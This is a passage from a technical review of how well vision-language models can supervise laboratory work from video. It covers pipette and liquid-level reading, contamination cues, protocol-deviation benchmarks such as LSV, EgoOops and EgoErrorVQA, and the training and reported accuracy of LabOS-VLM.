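The two benchmarks use different instruments and tolerances, so the table can't show how much models improved in a year. But in both, models read displays much more accurately than scales. Reading a display is a form of text recognition, which models do well. To read a scale, a model has to find exactly where an edge falls between two marks and convert that position into a number.

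Gemini 3.8 Flash's 95% on displays comes from pictures that showed the gauge clearly. Perrault and colleagues report that scores on the reading tasks were 58 to 70 percentage points lower on pictures that didn't meet the benchmark's standard for a good view. A wearable camera will often get a poor view of a display that passes briefly in front of it.

A correct setting doesn't prove a correct transfer, because a badly calibrated pipette delivers the wrong volume even when its display shows the right one. Laboratories check calibration by weighing the water a pipette dispenses, since 10 µl of water weighs about 10 mg.

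### How far the plunger moves

On a typical pipette, the dial sets how far the plunger can travel before the first stop. If the plunger of a 100 µl pipette travels 15 mm at full volume, it travels 1.5 mm for 10 µl and 1.65 mm for 11 µl. That difference is about one pixel at LSV's full resolution, so a model couldn't measure volume from plunger travel with any precision.

The model might still catch large errors. If the second stop is 3 mm beyond the first, pressing to the second stop before drawing up liquid moves the plunger an extra 19 pixels. The worker's thumb covers the top of the plunger, but the model could track the thumb instead, since they move together.

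Plunger speed also matters, because letting the plunger snap back can draw air into the tip. The movement takes a fraction of a second, so at one frame a second, a plunger that snapped back can look the same as one that rose slowly. More frames would help, but Li and colleagues tested 2025 models on paired everyday clips and found them poor at judging whether someone did an action slowly or quickly. None of the studies in this section scored a model on plunger movement.

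### Liquid in the tip

The liquid in the tip is more direct evidence of the volume, but the differences can be tiny. In a tip 4 mm wide inside, 10 µl forms a column 0.8 mm tall. That column is about 5 pixels tall at the full LSV resolution with a 60 cm view (6.4 pixels per millimetre), and less than one pixel tall in the small copies (1.1 pixels per millimetre).

Pipette tips taper, which makes errors in small volumes easier to see. Where the tip is 1 mm wide, 10 µl stands almost 13 mm tall, and an error of 1 µl changes the height by 1.3 mm. That is 8 pixels at full resolution, compared with half a pixel in the wide part of the tip. However, the column is only about 6 pixels wide, and it is usually clear liquid inside clear plastic.

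*AEGIS*, the July 2026 monitoring system for pipetting robots, includes a test of whether a general-purpose model can detect liquid that should have left the tip. A webcam took one frame a second, with a black panel as the background. For each transfer, software cropped four frames around the tip, showing it as it drew up liquid, on the way to the well, as it dispensed and afterwards. A simple statistical model, fitted to normal transfers, picked out unusual ones and sent them to Claude Opus 4.7, which decided whether to pause the robot. In a second arrangement, Claude received every transfer after the first few, which were used for calibration. The table shows how many planted failures each arrangement caught in five runs.

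| Planted failure | Liquid | Claude checks unusual transfers | Claude checks every transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some liquid left in the tip | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Nothing drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With only five runs, even a score of five out of five is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 57%. The difference between dye and water is still large, and the single detection with water came with low confidence and the wrong type of failure. Most liquids in a PCR set-up are as clear as water, so the water result is more relevant to that work.

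The last row shows a different weakness. After dispensing, a tip that never held any liquid looks the same as one that has emptied normally, so only the earlier frames can distinguish them. Claude had those frames but often reported that the tip had emptied normally. The developers also had to state the liquid's colour in the prompt to stop Claude from reporting red liquid in an empty tip during a run with water. Both errors resemble context guessing.

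The statistical model was an unreliable filter. In a separate test on recorded transfers, it caught 23 of 36 failures but also flagged 6 of 10 normal transfers, so its balanced accuracy was about 52%, close to chance. Its scores tended to be higher for failures than for normal transfers, which suggests that the threshold was a large part of the problem. Skipping the filter and sending every transfer to Claude raises the estimated cost from $1.63 to $10.33 a plate.

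Larger amounts of leftover liquid seemed easier to detect. The statistical model caught all three failures in which three-quarters of the liquid stayed in the tip, two of three when half stayed and one of three when a quarter stayed. It caught one of six air bubbles. With a smaller pipette, for volumes up to 20 µl, it caught 31% of failures. The developers attribute the low rate to the camera's resolution, but the software also shrank every crop to 48 by 48 pixels, which may have removed more detail.

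A closer camera and a trained classifier can detect bubbles far more accurately. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs*, programmed a robot to hold each filled tip in front of a fixed industrial camera. They trained an image classifier to detect whether the tip contained a bubble, and it was right on 478 of 480 test images (99.6%). The images included clear liquid and liquid in four colours.

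That classifier is not a vision-language model, and its task was easier than a bench supervisor's because the tip was still, centred and in focus, and the training and test images came from the same set-up. During collection, an earlier classifier automatically labelled the images for which its confidence was high, which may have favoured clear-cut cases. Even so, the result suggests that a camera can pick up clear liquid. A person could get some of the same benefit by pausing with the tip in front of a camera before dispensing.

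Another approach is to compare several tips. AutoLab, a 2025 dataset by Dabouei and colleagues, contains videos for detecting anomalies in automated laboratories. Jiang, Long and colleagues ran a three-stage system on it in *Agentic Vision-Language Models for Biomedical Anomaly Detection and Differential Biomedical Image Analysis*. The system identifies and outlines the objects, tracks how each one changes, and uses a vision-language model to reason about what went wrong. In their example, it reports that the fourth tip in a row repeatedly has less liquid than the others, or none. The neighbouring tips act as a reference, so the model doesn't have to measure a volume. However, Jiang and colleagues report no scores, and one successful example doesn't show how often the system misses a fault or reports one that isn't there.

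The abstract *Video Anomaly Detection for Laboratory Automation* reports that a trained detector reached an AUC of 98.79% on videos of liquid transfers, which appear to come from the AutoLab data. Given one abnormal and one normal video, the detector would give the abnormal one the higher anomaly score about 99 times in 100. The AUC does not measure whether the detector can identify the cause of an anomaly or estimate the missing volume.

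Some laboratory monitors don't try to check liquids. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) describes a webcam system that checks whether the right plates and racks are in the right places before a robot starts. It classified 95.1% of items correctly on a finished set-up, but it does not measure volumes, monitor pipetting or detect a single missing tip in a rack.

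### Liquid levels and transparent vessels

In a tube or cylinder, surface tension curves the top of the liquid into a meniscus. Water should be read at the bottom of the curve, from eye level, but a head-worn camera usually looks down at it. In a tube 16 mm wide, seen from 30 degrees above the horizontal, the far edge of the liquid lines up with a mark on the near side that is more than 9 mm too high. A model that uses that mark will overestimate the volume by about 1.9 ml.

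*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* lists reading the wrong edge of the meniscus as one of the models' typical mistakes. In one case it describes, Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the value of the small divisions on a measuring cylinder but still gave the right volume because a second mistake cancelled out the first. A test that scores only the final number would count this answer as correct.

Detailed instructions on how to read each instrument hardly helped, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score on the photographs from 30.2% to 31.8% and GPT-5's from 19.8% to 19.9%. Longer reasoning also made little difference to the models tested with and without it. The models usually named the right unit, so their main difficulty seems to be locating the edge or pointer precisely.

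One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also gave multiples of ten far more often than they were correct. In a laboratory, this could hide errors, because protocols use round numbers too. If the protocol calls for 50 ml and the cylinder contains 46 ml, a model that guesses 50 will miss the mistake.

In a wide, shallow vessel, the liquid level can be useless for measuring volume. A culture dish 10 cm wide with 10 ml of medium has a layer only 1.3 mm deep. If the worker adds 9 ml instead, the surface is 0.13 mm lower, which is less than a pixel even at LSV's full resolution. A model would do better to read the pipette or count how many times the worker fills it.

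Moving a vessel makes the liquid tilt and slosh, so a single height no longer gives the volume. *Phys-Liquid* (2025) addresses this problem with 97,200 simulated images of transparent liquids in rotating containers. Its method outlines the liquid, produces outlines for several views, reconstructs the liquid's shape in 3D and scales it to real dimensions. The method is specialised for estimating volumes and needs information about scale that most bench video lacks.

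Findings on transparent vessels themselves are mixed. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models on safety questions about pictures from four cameras on a laboratory robot. When they mapped where a model's attention fell in a picture, it was concentrated on solid, high-contrast objects and largely missed the glassware, which they call "perceptual blindness".

Attention maps are only indirect evidence, since a model can still use information from an area that receives little attention. LABSHIELD does not score glassware separately. In its closest category, the state of objects, GPT-5.2 answered 61.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly and o3 answered 72.4%. People answered 88.4% correctly across all the perception questions, which also cover symbols and positions.

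Picture quality accounts for at least some of the difficulty. In tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 recognized details such as transparent glassware better when images were enlarged from 300 by 300 pixels to 700 by 700. Close views from the robot's wrists were also more useful than distant views for judging fine-grained hazards.

*From Sensing to Reasoning*, a study of models as assistants for self-driving laboratories, found that GPT models detected transparent vessels accurately. No model exceeded 80% overall accuracy, but that score also covered following protocols and safety rules, so it doesn't measure how well models see glass. The study doesn't necessarily contradict LABSHIELD, because a bright rim can be enough to reveal a beaker, while the level of clear liquid inside may be visible only as a faint line.

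### What contamination looks like

A model can look for the act that causes contamination, such as a tip touching the bench, or for visible signs of contamination in the sample. The signs often appear long after the act, and most have harmless explanations.

| Sign | When it can appear | What can look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Splash or stray droplet | At once, until it dries | Condensation or a harmless drop of water |
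| Cloudy medium | Usually hours to days later | Loose cells, solids coming out of solution, or fogged plastic |
| Change in the medium's colour | Usually hours to days later | Crowded healthy cells or a change in lighting |
| Stray colonies on a plate | Usually the next day or later | Colonies that belong there, or bubbles in the gel |

Liquid medium starts to look cloudy at roughly ten million bacteria per millilitre. If 100 bacteria fall into 10 ml of medium, the starting density is 10 per millilitre, and they have to multiply a millionfold before the medium looks cloudy. That takes about 20 doublings, or about ten hours at 30 minutes per doubling. LSV sessions last only minutes, so a recording that shows the contaminating mistake will almost never show the growth. If the medium is already cloudy in the recording, the contamination probably happened earlier.

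Colour is also an ambiguous sign of contamination. Many cell-culture media contain phenol red, a dye that turns yellow as the medium becomes acidic. Bacteria can cause this, but so can a dense layer of healthy cells that needs fresh medium. Medium left in ordinary air turns pinker as it loses carbon dioxide. A camera's automatic colour correction can also shift the shade, so the same flask may look different in two recordings. A bottle of fresh medium in the frame would give the model a colour reference.

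To judge cloudiness, microbiologists sometimes hold a tube in front of a card with black lines and check how sharp the lines look. A model could use the same cue, but the worker would have to show the tube to the camera. The worker would also have to show colonies to the camera, because a colony 1 mm across is only about 6 pixels wide at LSV's full resolution and about one pixel wide in the small copies, where it could be mistaken for dust or a reflection.

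Of the signs in the table, only splashes occur at the moment of the mistake. Like a dropped tip, the drop stays visible after it lands, so sparsely sampled frames can still show it. But a clear drop is hard to see on a pale bench, and one that lands in the neighbouring tube disappears into the liquid there.

A microscope can reveal bacteria or yeast before the medium turns cloudy. Laboratories need separate tests for mycoplasmas and stray DNA, which aren't visible under the microscope.

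There is little evidence on whether models recognise the visible signs. *AEGIS* doesn't check its footage for contamination. Joshi and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to colour changes and menisci, but they demonstrated it only on pipette displays. Chakraborty and colleagues included images of spills, but didn't ask the models to judge whether a sample was spoiled.

*LABSHIELD* also includes scenes with unsealed reagents and possible leaks, and it asks models to list everything unsafe. On average, 36.8% of the items listed by either GPT-5.2 or the experts appeared in both lists, compared with 87.8% for people. The lists mix many kinds of hazard, so these scores are little evidence of how well models notice cloudy medium or stray colonies.

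Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by adding baker's yeast to half of a set of flasks, photographing all of them every hour, and comparing when people and models first detect the cloudiness. The flasks without yeast would show how often people and models raise false alarms.

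## Finding departures from a protocol in a full recording

LSV's protocol for setting up a PCR has 13 steps. To check a recording of someone following it, a model must match the footage to the steps and then report any deviations from the protocol. The worker may have skipped a step, done it out of order, spent the wrong amount of time on it, or done it incorrectly.

To report a skipped step, the model has to search the whole recording. Checking the order of steps requires the start time of each one, and checking a step's duration also requires its end time.

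### Matching footage to steps

A common approach is to cut the recording into short clips and score how well each clip matches the text of each step. The software then assigns a stretch of clips to each step so that the total score between clips and their assigned steps is as high as possible. It usually requires the stretches to follow the protocol's order. *EgoOops* (Haneji, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) used Drop-DTW, which can also leave out steps and clips that have no good match.

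Requiring a fixed order helps when steps look alike. Adding water and adding primers look nearly identical on video, but the software can tell them apart if it assumes the water came first. The same assumption hides errors. If the worker adds the primers first, the software may swap the two labels and report no error. If the liquids look different, it may match one addition, drop the other and wrongly report that the worker skipped a step.

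Checking the order separately can cause many false alarms. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares published error detectors for everyday tasks. One detector, PREGO, uses a language model to predict the worker's next action from the actions so far, and reports an error if the worker does something else. In videos of toy assembly, a version given the true action labels caught 94.0% of errors, but only 30.7% of its alarms were correct. In videos of people putting up a tent, it caught 86.7% of errors, and 10.7% of its alarms were correct. Some of the false alarms probably occur because many tasks have more than one acceptable next step.

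Laboratory work has acceptable departures too. In several LSV recordings of DNA samples being loaded onto a gel, the worker follows a different order of steps from the protocol, but the labels list no error. In two recordings of a practice mixing procedure that are labeled correct, the worker skips the fifth step, which appears to be a wait. A model that reported these departures would be correct according to the written protocol, but a grader using LSV's labels would count them as false alarms.

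Detecting timing errors also depends on how precisely people can mark when a step begins and ends. When two people marked the steps in EgoOops videos, their intervals overlapped by 88.8% on average. For a 30-second step, that is a disagreement of about 3 seconds. A test with labels like these could detect a missing 15-minute incubation but not a 10-second mix that the worker ended 3 seconds early.

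### The LSV session test

Cong and colleagues used LSV to test whether models could interpret whole sessions. Experts wrote a reference protocol for each session, and researchers then filmed themselves doing the work. Some made deliberate mistakes. In one cell-culture session, for example, the worker did not wash the cells before adding the enzyme that loosens them from the dish. The longest session lasted 45 minutes.

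*Supplementary Methods and Notes*, the LabOS supplement, gives the following totals. The glasses recorded the wearer's view, while most of the action cameras filmed from a fixed position.

| Camera | Place | Videos | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart glasses | Bench | 35 | 11 |
| Smart glasses | Culture room, clean room or similar | 80 | 8 |
| Action camera | Bench | 49 | 9 |
| Action camera | Culture room or similar | 78 | 8 |
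| Total | | 242 | 36 |

Five experts marked when each step started and stopped, labelled the errors, and noted important materials and settings. Cong and colleagues then gave four models two tasks. In "protocol alignment", the model wrote out the protocol that the worker in a video seemed to be following, but didn't have to give the timing of each step. In "issue identification", it listed any errors.

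Human experts and GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 5. This is a condensed version of the rubric for errors.

| Score | Recording with errors | Error-free recording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Found every error and invented none | Reported no errors |
| 4 | Found most errors, with at most one minor miss or invention | – |
| 3 | Found some errors, with clear misses or several minor inventions | – |
| 2 | Found few errors, or reported several wrong ones | Invented errors, least severe |
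| 1 | Mostly wrong | Invented errors |
| 0 | Found none of the errors | Many or major invented errors |

Under the rubric, the effect of a false alarm on the score depends heavily on whether the recording contains a real error. A model that finds the one real error but also reports a minor one that didn't happen can still score 4, while a model that reports the same false error in an error-free recording scores 2 at most. The rubric also allows approximate times, or no time at all if the event is clear, so a good score doesn't prove that the model located the error.

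These are the average scores from the supplement. All four models date from 2024 or 2025.

| | Protocol, experts | Protocol, GPT-5 | Errors, experts | Errors, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.40 | 1.60 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.83 | 1.24 | 2.03 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.93 | 0.50 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Cosmos-Reason-1 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The experts and GPT-5 differ in how they rank the models as well as in how strictly they grade. The experts put GPT-4o first at finding errors, slightly ahead of Gemini, while GPT-5 gave GPT-4o little more than half of Gemini's score. The experts also thought Cosmos-Reason-1, a model from NVIDIA, wrote the second-best protocols, which GPT-5 scored at 0.60.

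Some scores in Cong and colleagues' main text also differ from those in the supplement. For protocols, Gemini scores 2.86 in the main text and 2.40 in the supplement, while Cosmos-Reason-1 scores 2.24 and 2.20. Neither document explains the differences. The supplement includes the graders' instructions but not the models', so it is unclear whether the models had the reference protocol when they looked for errors. Without it, they could have recognised a dropped tip but would have had to guess whether the worker left out a reagent.

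The error scores don't separate skipped steps from badly done ones. Most of the staged errors in LSV are skipped steps, so a low score may mainly reflect trouble detecting them. Cong and colleagues also report more than 90% accuracy for LabOS's own model, but on a different scale, so that figure isn't comparable with these averages.

### What a model that always answers "no errors" would score

The rubric gives full marks for reporting no errors in an error-free recording, so always answering "no errors" would beat GPT-4o's score of 2.03 if more than 41% of the recordings were error-free. The supplement describes an equal split between recordings with and without errors. With that split, always answering "no errors" would average 2.5, more than any of the four models scored, and a model that found every real error but also reported a false one in every error-free recording could average at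 most 3.5.

The supplement doesn't identify the videos that the graders scored, however, and the baseline depends heavily on which ones they were.

| Videos scored | Average for always answering "no errors" |
|---|---|
| Half with errors | 2.5 |
| All 242, with at most 36 containing errors | At least 4.26 |
| Only videos with errors | 0 |

The averages appear to come from far fewer than 242 videos. GPT-5 gave whole-number scores, so at least 16 videos were needed to produce its four error averages (28/16 for Gemini, 13/16 for Cosmos-Reason-1 and 17/16 for the other two). If the true number were large, all four averages would match sixteenths by chance only about once in 1,500 times. Sixteen scores also reproduce the four spreads reported with these averages, provided the spreads are standard deviations; the supplement labels them standard errors. The experts' eight averages all fit 30 ratings,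 which could be five experts rating six videos each.

LSV's public list of action-camera recordings contains 16 different error descriptions. If GPT-5 graded those recordings, every test video had an error, and always answering "no errors" would have scored 0. This is only a guess based on a matching number, but the comparison with 2.5 holds only if the supplement's description of the dataset also applies to the videos the graders scored.

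With so few videos, the small standard errors for the experts' scores, such as 0.03 for GPT-4o, are misleading. They can't all come from 30 separate ratings, because 30 whole-number ratings that average 2.40 have a standard error of at least 0.09, and the supplement gives 0.06 for Gemini's protocols. The standard errors may instead reflect how closely the experts' averages agreed, in which case they don't indicate how much the scores would change with different videos.

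### Writing the protocol from a recording

A laboratory's written protocol often leaves out details that experienced workers know. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025) describes an AI agent that tries to record those details by combining written instructions with video and speech from people doing the work. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry and a co-author at Google developed it for proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins.

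The preprint *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing laboratory practice* describes an agent that can write a protocol from a researcher's own video and look for errors in how people carry out a procedure. It also judges whether an instrument is ready for use by comparing the instrument's current performance with past decisions. The agent identified common mistakes, but its spatial recognition and its recognition of specialised items still needed improvement. Weak spatial recognition is a serious problem at the bench, where a mistake can be as small as putting the pipette tip into the neighbouring tube.

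Speech can supply information that the picture lacks. If a worker says "now the primers" while adding a clear liquid, the model no longer has to identify the liquid by sight. But the words describe what the worker intends to do, not necessarily what they do. If the worker announces the primers but picks up the wrong tube, the model could record the step as correct. A test of perception should therefore also include a run without sound.

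When a model writes a protocol from a video of an expert, the protocol will contain a mistake if the expert makes a small slip or the model misreads a step. The model would then report a deviation when a later worker did that step properly. Someone who knows the procedure has to check the protocol before anyone uses it to judge other people's work.

### Giving the model rules for each step

A model may miss an error because it doesn't know what to look for at that moment. Xu and Zhao (2026) tested this in *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception for Laboratory Safety*, using videos from ProBio, the molecular biology dataset. Their system looks only for safety problems, but some of these, such as open tubes, can also contaminate a sample.

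The system cuts a video into one-second clips. A trained classifier assigns each clip to one of 77 steps, and a program uses the results to identify which of 12 experiments the video shows. The system then retrieves a safety sheet for the current step that lists hazards, required protective equipment and forbidden actions. Qwen3-VL (2025) checks which of the listed equipment is visible and how people are using it. Finally, the model reports any problems, based on the video, the safety sheet and the equipment check.

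Xu and Zhao compared this with Qwen3-VL working from the video alone. An expert listed the problems in 80 segments and gave each problem 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how well the system covered it. If the system reported a problem that wasn't on the list, the expert checked the video and marked the report on the same scale. A segment's score is the average of all these marks, so wrong extra reports reduce it.

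The mean score rose from 0.4352 with video alone to 0.6430 with the full system. The missing rate, the share of segments where the system didn't fully cover every problem on the expert's list, fell from 65% (52 segments) to 33.75% (27 segments).

In one 65-second example, a worker puts purified DNA into tubes. The expert found five problems: a bystander without a lab coat or gloves, a worker without goggles, tubes without visible labels, tubes left open, and someone using a phone. The full system found the first four and scored 0.80. With video alone, Qwen3-VL found only the missing protective equipment and also reported that someone was standing too close. Its score is 0.33 if the extra report was wrong, or 0.50 if it was right. Both versions missed the phone, which appears in only a few frames, so the segment counts towards the missing rate for both.

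The safety sheet helped the model notice problems that remain visible for a long time, such as open and unlabelled tubes, but didn't make brief events easier to perceive. The experiment added the sheet and the equipment check together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Some of the gain may come from guessing, since a sheet that stresses labelling could lead the model to report labels as missing whenever it can't read them. The scoring would count such a guess as an error only in segments where the tubes were labelled.

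The classifier identified the step correctly in 89.5% of test segments, and the correct step was among its top three choices in 97.3%. Those segments lasted from a few seconds to tens of seconds, so the classifier may do worse on the one-second clips that the full system uses. Many of its mistakes came from confusing steps with similar movements and objects, such as weighing agarose (the powder used to make gels) and adding it to the liquid.

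Xu and Zhao's "protocol alignment" stage ignores the order of the steps. It adds up the probabilities of all the steps in an experiment for each clip, then averages the logarithms of these sums over the clips, so shuffling the clips would give the same result. The system also produces its reports segment by segment, and a skipped step has no segment. It would need another stage to compare the steps it found with the full protocol.

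### Locating a step before judging it

Haneji and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty comes from finding the right footage. Their dataset, EgoOops, has 50 videos, totalling 6.8 hours, of four graduate students following written instructions while wearing head-mounted cameras. Two of the five tasks are simple chemistry. In one, the students mix detergent and fluorescent paint and look at the colours under ultraviolet light. In the other, they drop solutions onto small metal plates. The other three tasks are building circuits, stacking toy blocks and making cardboard boxes.

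For each task, half of the recordings contain deliberate mistakes, and the rest contain some accidental ones. The labels cover mistakes in how the students carried out a step, including picking up the wrong object or causing an accident, but not skipped or reordered steps. Five of the 11 accidents happened with the metal plates, where students had to use tweezers and drop liquid into a narrow space, which is similar to the fine handling in laboratory work.

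Haneji and colleagues trained a system to find each step in the video and classify it as correct, a mistake or a correction. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the system ranks real mistakes above false alarms.

| | System finds the steps | System gets the true start and end times |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Video and instructions | 2.5 | 34.7 |

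The system was almost useless when it had to find the steps itself, even though a detection had to overlap the true interval by only 10% to 30% to count as correct. Small models had the same weakness in *LabRobFail*, where they were much worse at locating robot failures in time than at detecting them.

The instructions also made a large difference, since using tape is a mistake only if the text calls for glue. But some of the gain could have come from the text identifying the step. If students made most of their mistakes at certain steps, the system could learn which steps were likely to contain mistakes without using the video. The comparison doesn't include a text-only run, which would have shown how much this mattered.

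In a separate test, general-purpose models received the true start and end times, the whole procedure and the text of the current step. The prompt included a warning that missing a mistake would be worse than raising a false alarm. The counts below are calculated from the reported precision and sensitivity.

| | Mistakes caught, of 88 | False alarms, of 450 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
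| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 27 | 9 | 64% |
| InternVL2.5-8B (2024) | 30 | 33 | 63% |
| Classifier trained on EgoOops | 43 | 80 | 66% |

Qwen2-VL raised few alarms despite the warning. Three-quarters of its alarms were correct, but it missed more than two-thirds of the mistakes. The trained classifier caught more mistakes but also raised many more false alarms, and its balanced accuracy was about the same. These results combine all five tasks, so the models may have done better or worse on the chemistry.

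The general-purpose models were poor at recognising corrections. Qwen2-VL identified one of the seven cases where a student noticed and fixed a mistake, and InternVL2.5 identified none. A supervisor who can't recognise corrections will tell workers about errors they have already fixed.

### Skipped steps compared with badly done ones

The benchmark *EgoErrorVQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores different kinds of error separately. It combines worn-camera videos from EgoOops with videos of cooking, tent assembly and toy assembly. In the multiple-choice part, a model gets the full procedure, definitions of eight types of error and frames from one step. It must decide whether the worker did the step correctly and, if not, name the type of error. In 1,310 of the 1,857 questions, the worker did the step correctly.

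The table gives results for three models that each received eight frames per step. All scores are percentages of right answers.

| | Always "correct" | GPT-4o (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 70.5 | 57.9 | 51.4 | 12.8 |
| Correct steps | 100 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 4.5 |
| Omission | 0 | 26.8 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Wrong order | 0 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 49.2 |
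| Wrong action | 0 | 9.6 | 13.4 | 62.2 |
| Wrong object | 0 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 35.6 |
| Unintended or unnecessary action | 0 | 70.5 | 32.8 | 0 |

People answered 85.9% of the questions correctly. The most accurate model, a specialised one called EgoGPT, scored 66.4%, less than it would have scored by labelling every step "correct". That comparison slightly understates the models' ability to detect errors, because a model gets no credit if it detects an error but names the wrong type. GPT-4o reported some kind of error in roughly half of the faulty steps, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in roughly 40% (both calculated from the published figures). Their balanced accuracy at telling faulty steps from correct ones was therefore about 60% and 55%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

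Qwen2.5-VL called nearly every correct step faulty, so its high scores for wrong actions and wrong order are weak evidence that it can detect those errors. GPT-4o accepted most correct steps, so its scores are more useful for comparing omissions with other errors. It identified omissions better than wrong actions, which doesn't fit the idea that omissions are always harder to detect. But the percentages suggest there were only about 56 omission questions, in which case GPT-4o's 26.8% is 15 right answers.

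The test also makes omissions easier to find than they would be in a full session, because the model gets frames from one stretch of video and a question about that stretch, so it doesn't have to search the recording. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL 32 frames instead of eight, it still didn't identify a single omission. Xu and colleagues got a similar result with their laboratory videos in 2025, when the best models were only slightly above chance at naming a step that had been cut from a segment.

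Li and colleagues also asked open questions, such as whether the worker had added an ingredient as instructed. Two small language models rated from 0 to 5 how closely each answer matched the reference. People averaged 3.77, and the best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 3.33. On the EgoOops videos, GPT-4o scored 3.50 and people 3.47. These scores are poor evidence of error detection, even though they look much better than the multiple-choice results. With the same 24 frames that gave it the best open-question average, Qwen2-VL identified only 18.6% of correct steps as correct in the multiple-choice part.

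Describing the video before judging it helped somewhat. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL find the relevant step in the procedure, describe the footage, and then choose an answer from the description alone. Its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 19.6%, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms, but it still identified no omissions. A description normally covers what happened, so a model is unlikely to notice what is missing unless it checks for each action the protocol requires.

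The benchmark is from August 2026, but the models tested on it are from 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published scores for late-2026 models on whole laboratory sessions. GPT-6 Astra's strong results on difficult general video questions suggest that it would do better than GPT-4o, but those questions seldom require a model to confirm that something never happened.

### From single steps to a whole session

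Even a low false-alarm rate per step adds up over a session. If a model passes each correct step with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it raises no false alarms on a correct 13-step PCR set-up with probability p¹³.

| Correct steps passed | Correct 13-step sessions with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 98% (Qwen2-VL-7B on EgoOops) | 23% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 75% (GPT-4o on EgoErrorVQA) | 98% |

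A model's mistakes tend to cluster, for example when the camera angle is bad for a whole session. Clustering would leave more sessions free of false alarms but put several in each of the others. If mistakes were independent, a model would have to pass 99.6% of correct steps to limit false alarms to one correct session in 20, which it could do by reporting almost no departures.

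## Whether training on laboratory video helps

General models may do badly on bench video because their training included so little of it. Everyday video rarely shows someone ejecting a pipette tip, and training on more examples could help a model recognize such actions. Scientific American compares this need for real-world data to that of self-driving cars, and reports that the LabOS glasses collect training data while they guide the wearer.

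Alternatively, more examples might not help much, because the evidence is already missing from the frames or lost in the vision encoder. For example, training can't recover a 0.3-second touch that falls between two frames.

Testing a trained model in a new laboratory can help show why training improved its performance. Most of the improvement should carry over if the model has learned what pipette tip reuse looks like, but much of it should disappear if the model has learned details specific to one collection of videos, such as the bench, the camera angle and how often errors occur.

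### How Cong and colleagues trained LabOS-VLM

Cong and colleagues trained LabOS-VLM in two stages, starting from Qwen-VL, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. They produced four sizes, from 7 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples with correct answers to make those answers more likely. According to *Supplementary Methods and Notes*, the examples were ten-second clips from FineBio and JoVE, paired with text about protocols, errors and equipment.

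To reduce computation, the team used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) gives the adapted form of each matrix W as W + (α/r)BA, where A and B are thin matrices of rank r and α sets the size of the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which Cong and colleagues used, A and B together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

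The second stage was reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a rule scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. LabOS-VLM wrote eight answers per question. It received an accuracy reward for matching the correct step or correction, and a format reward for writing its reasoning between special markers before the answer.

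GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and all eight answers are in the correct format. If two are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference version.

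If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the group provides no signal. A model that never detects tip reuse therefore can't learn to do so at this stage and would first have to learn it from the supervised examples. The accuracy reward also depends on the answer, so a lucky guess from context scores as high as a correct observation.

### What an accuracy of over 90% could mean

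Cong and colleagues reported in 2025 that the 235-billion-parameter version detected errors with more than 90% accuracy. It beat Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on every measure in the study. The accuracy figure is the share of short segments it correctly classified as compliant or violating, so it can't be compared with general models' 0-to-5 scores for whole LSV sessions.

Interpreting the 90% requires knowing how many segments were error-free, which neither the paper nor the supplement reports. The table shows how much this number matters for a model with exactly 90% accuracy.

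| Error-free segments | Accuracy of always answering "compliant" | Possible balanced accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% | 80–93% |
| 90% | 90% | 50–94% |
| 98% | 98% | 46–95% |

The result would be impressive if half the segments contained errors, but errors are usually short, so cutting up whole sessions produces mostly error-free segments. If half of all sessions contained one error, each session lasted three minutes and each error fitted into one ten-second segment, only one segment in 36 would contain an error. A model that always answered "compliant" would then be 97% accurate.

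The testers may have chosen a more even mix, but beating three general models doesn't prove that they did. On a test with few errors, a model that had learned to answer "compliant" nearly every time would beat a general model that raised some false alarms. The training could even have encouraged this, because if 95% of the training clips were compliant, always answering "compliant" would earn the accuracy reward 95% of the time.

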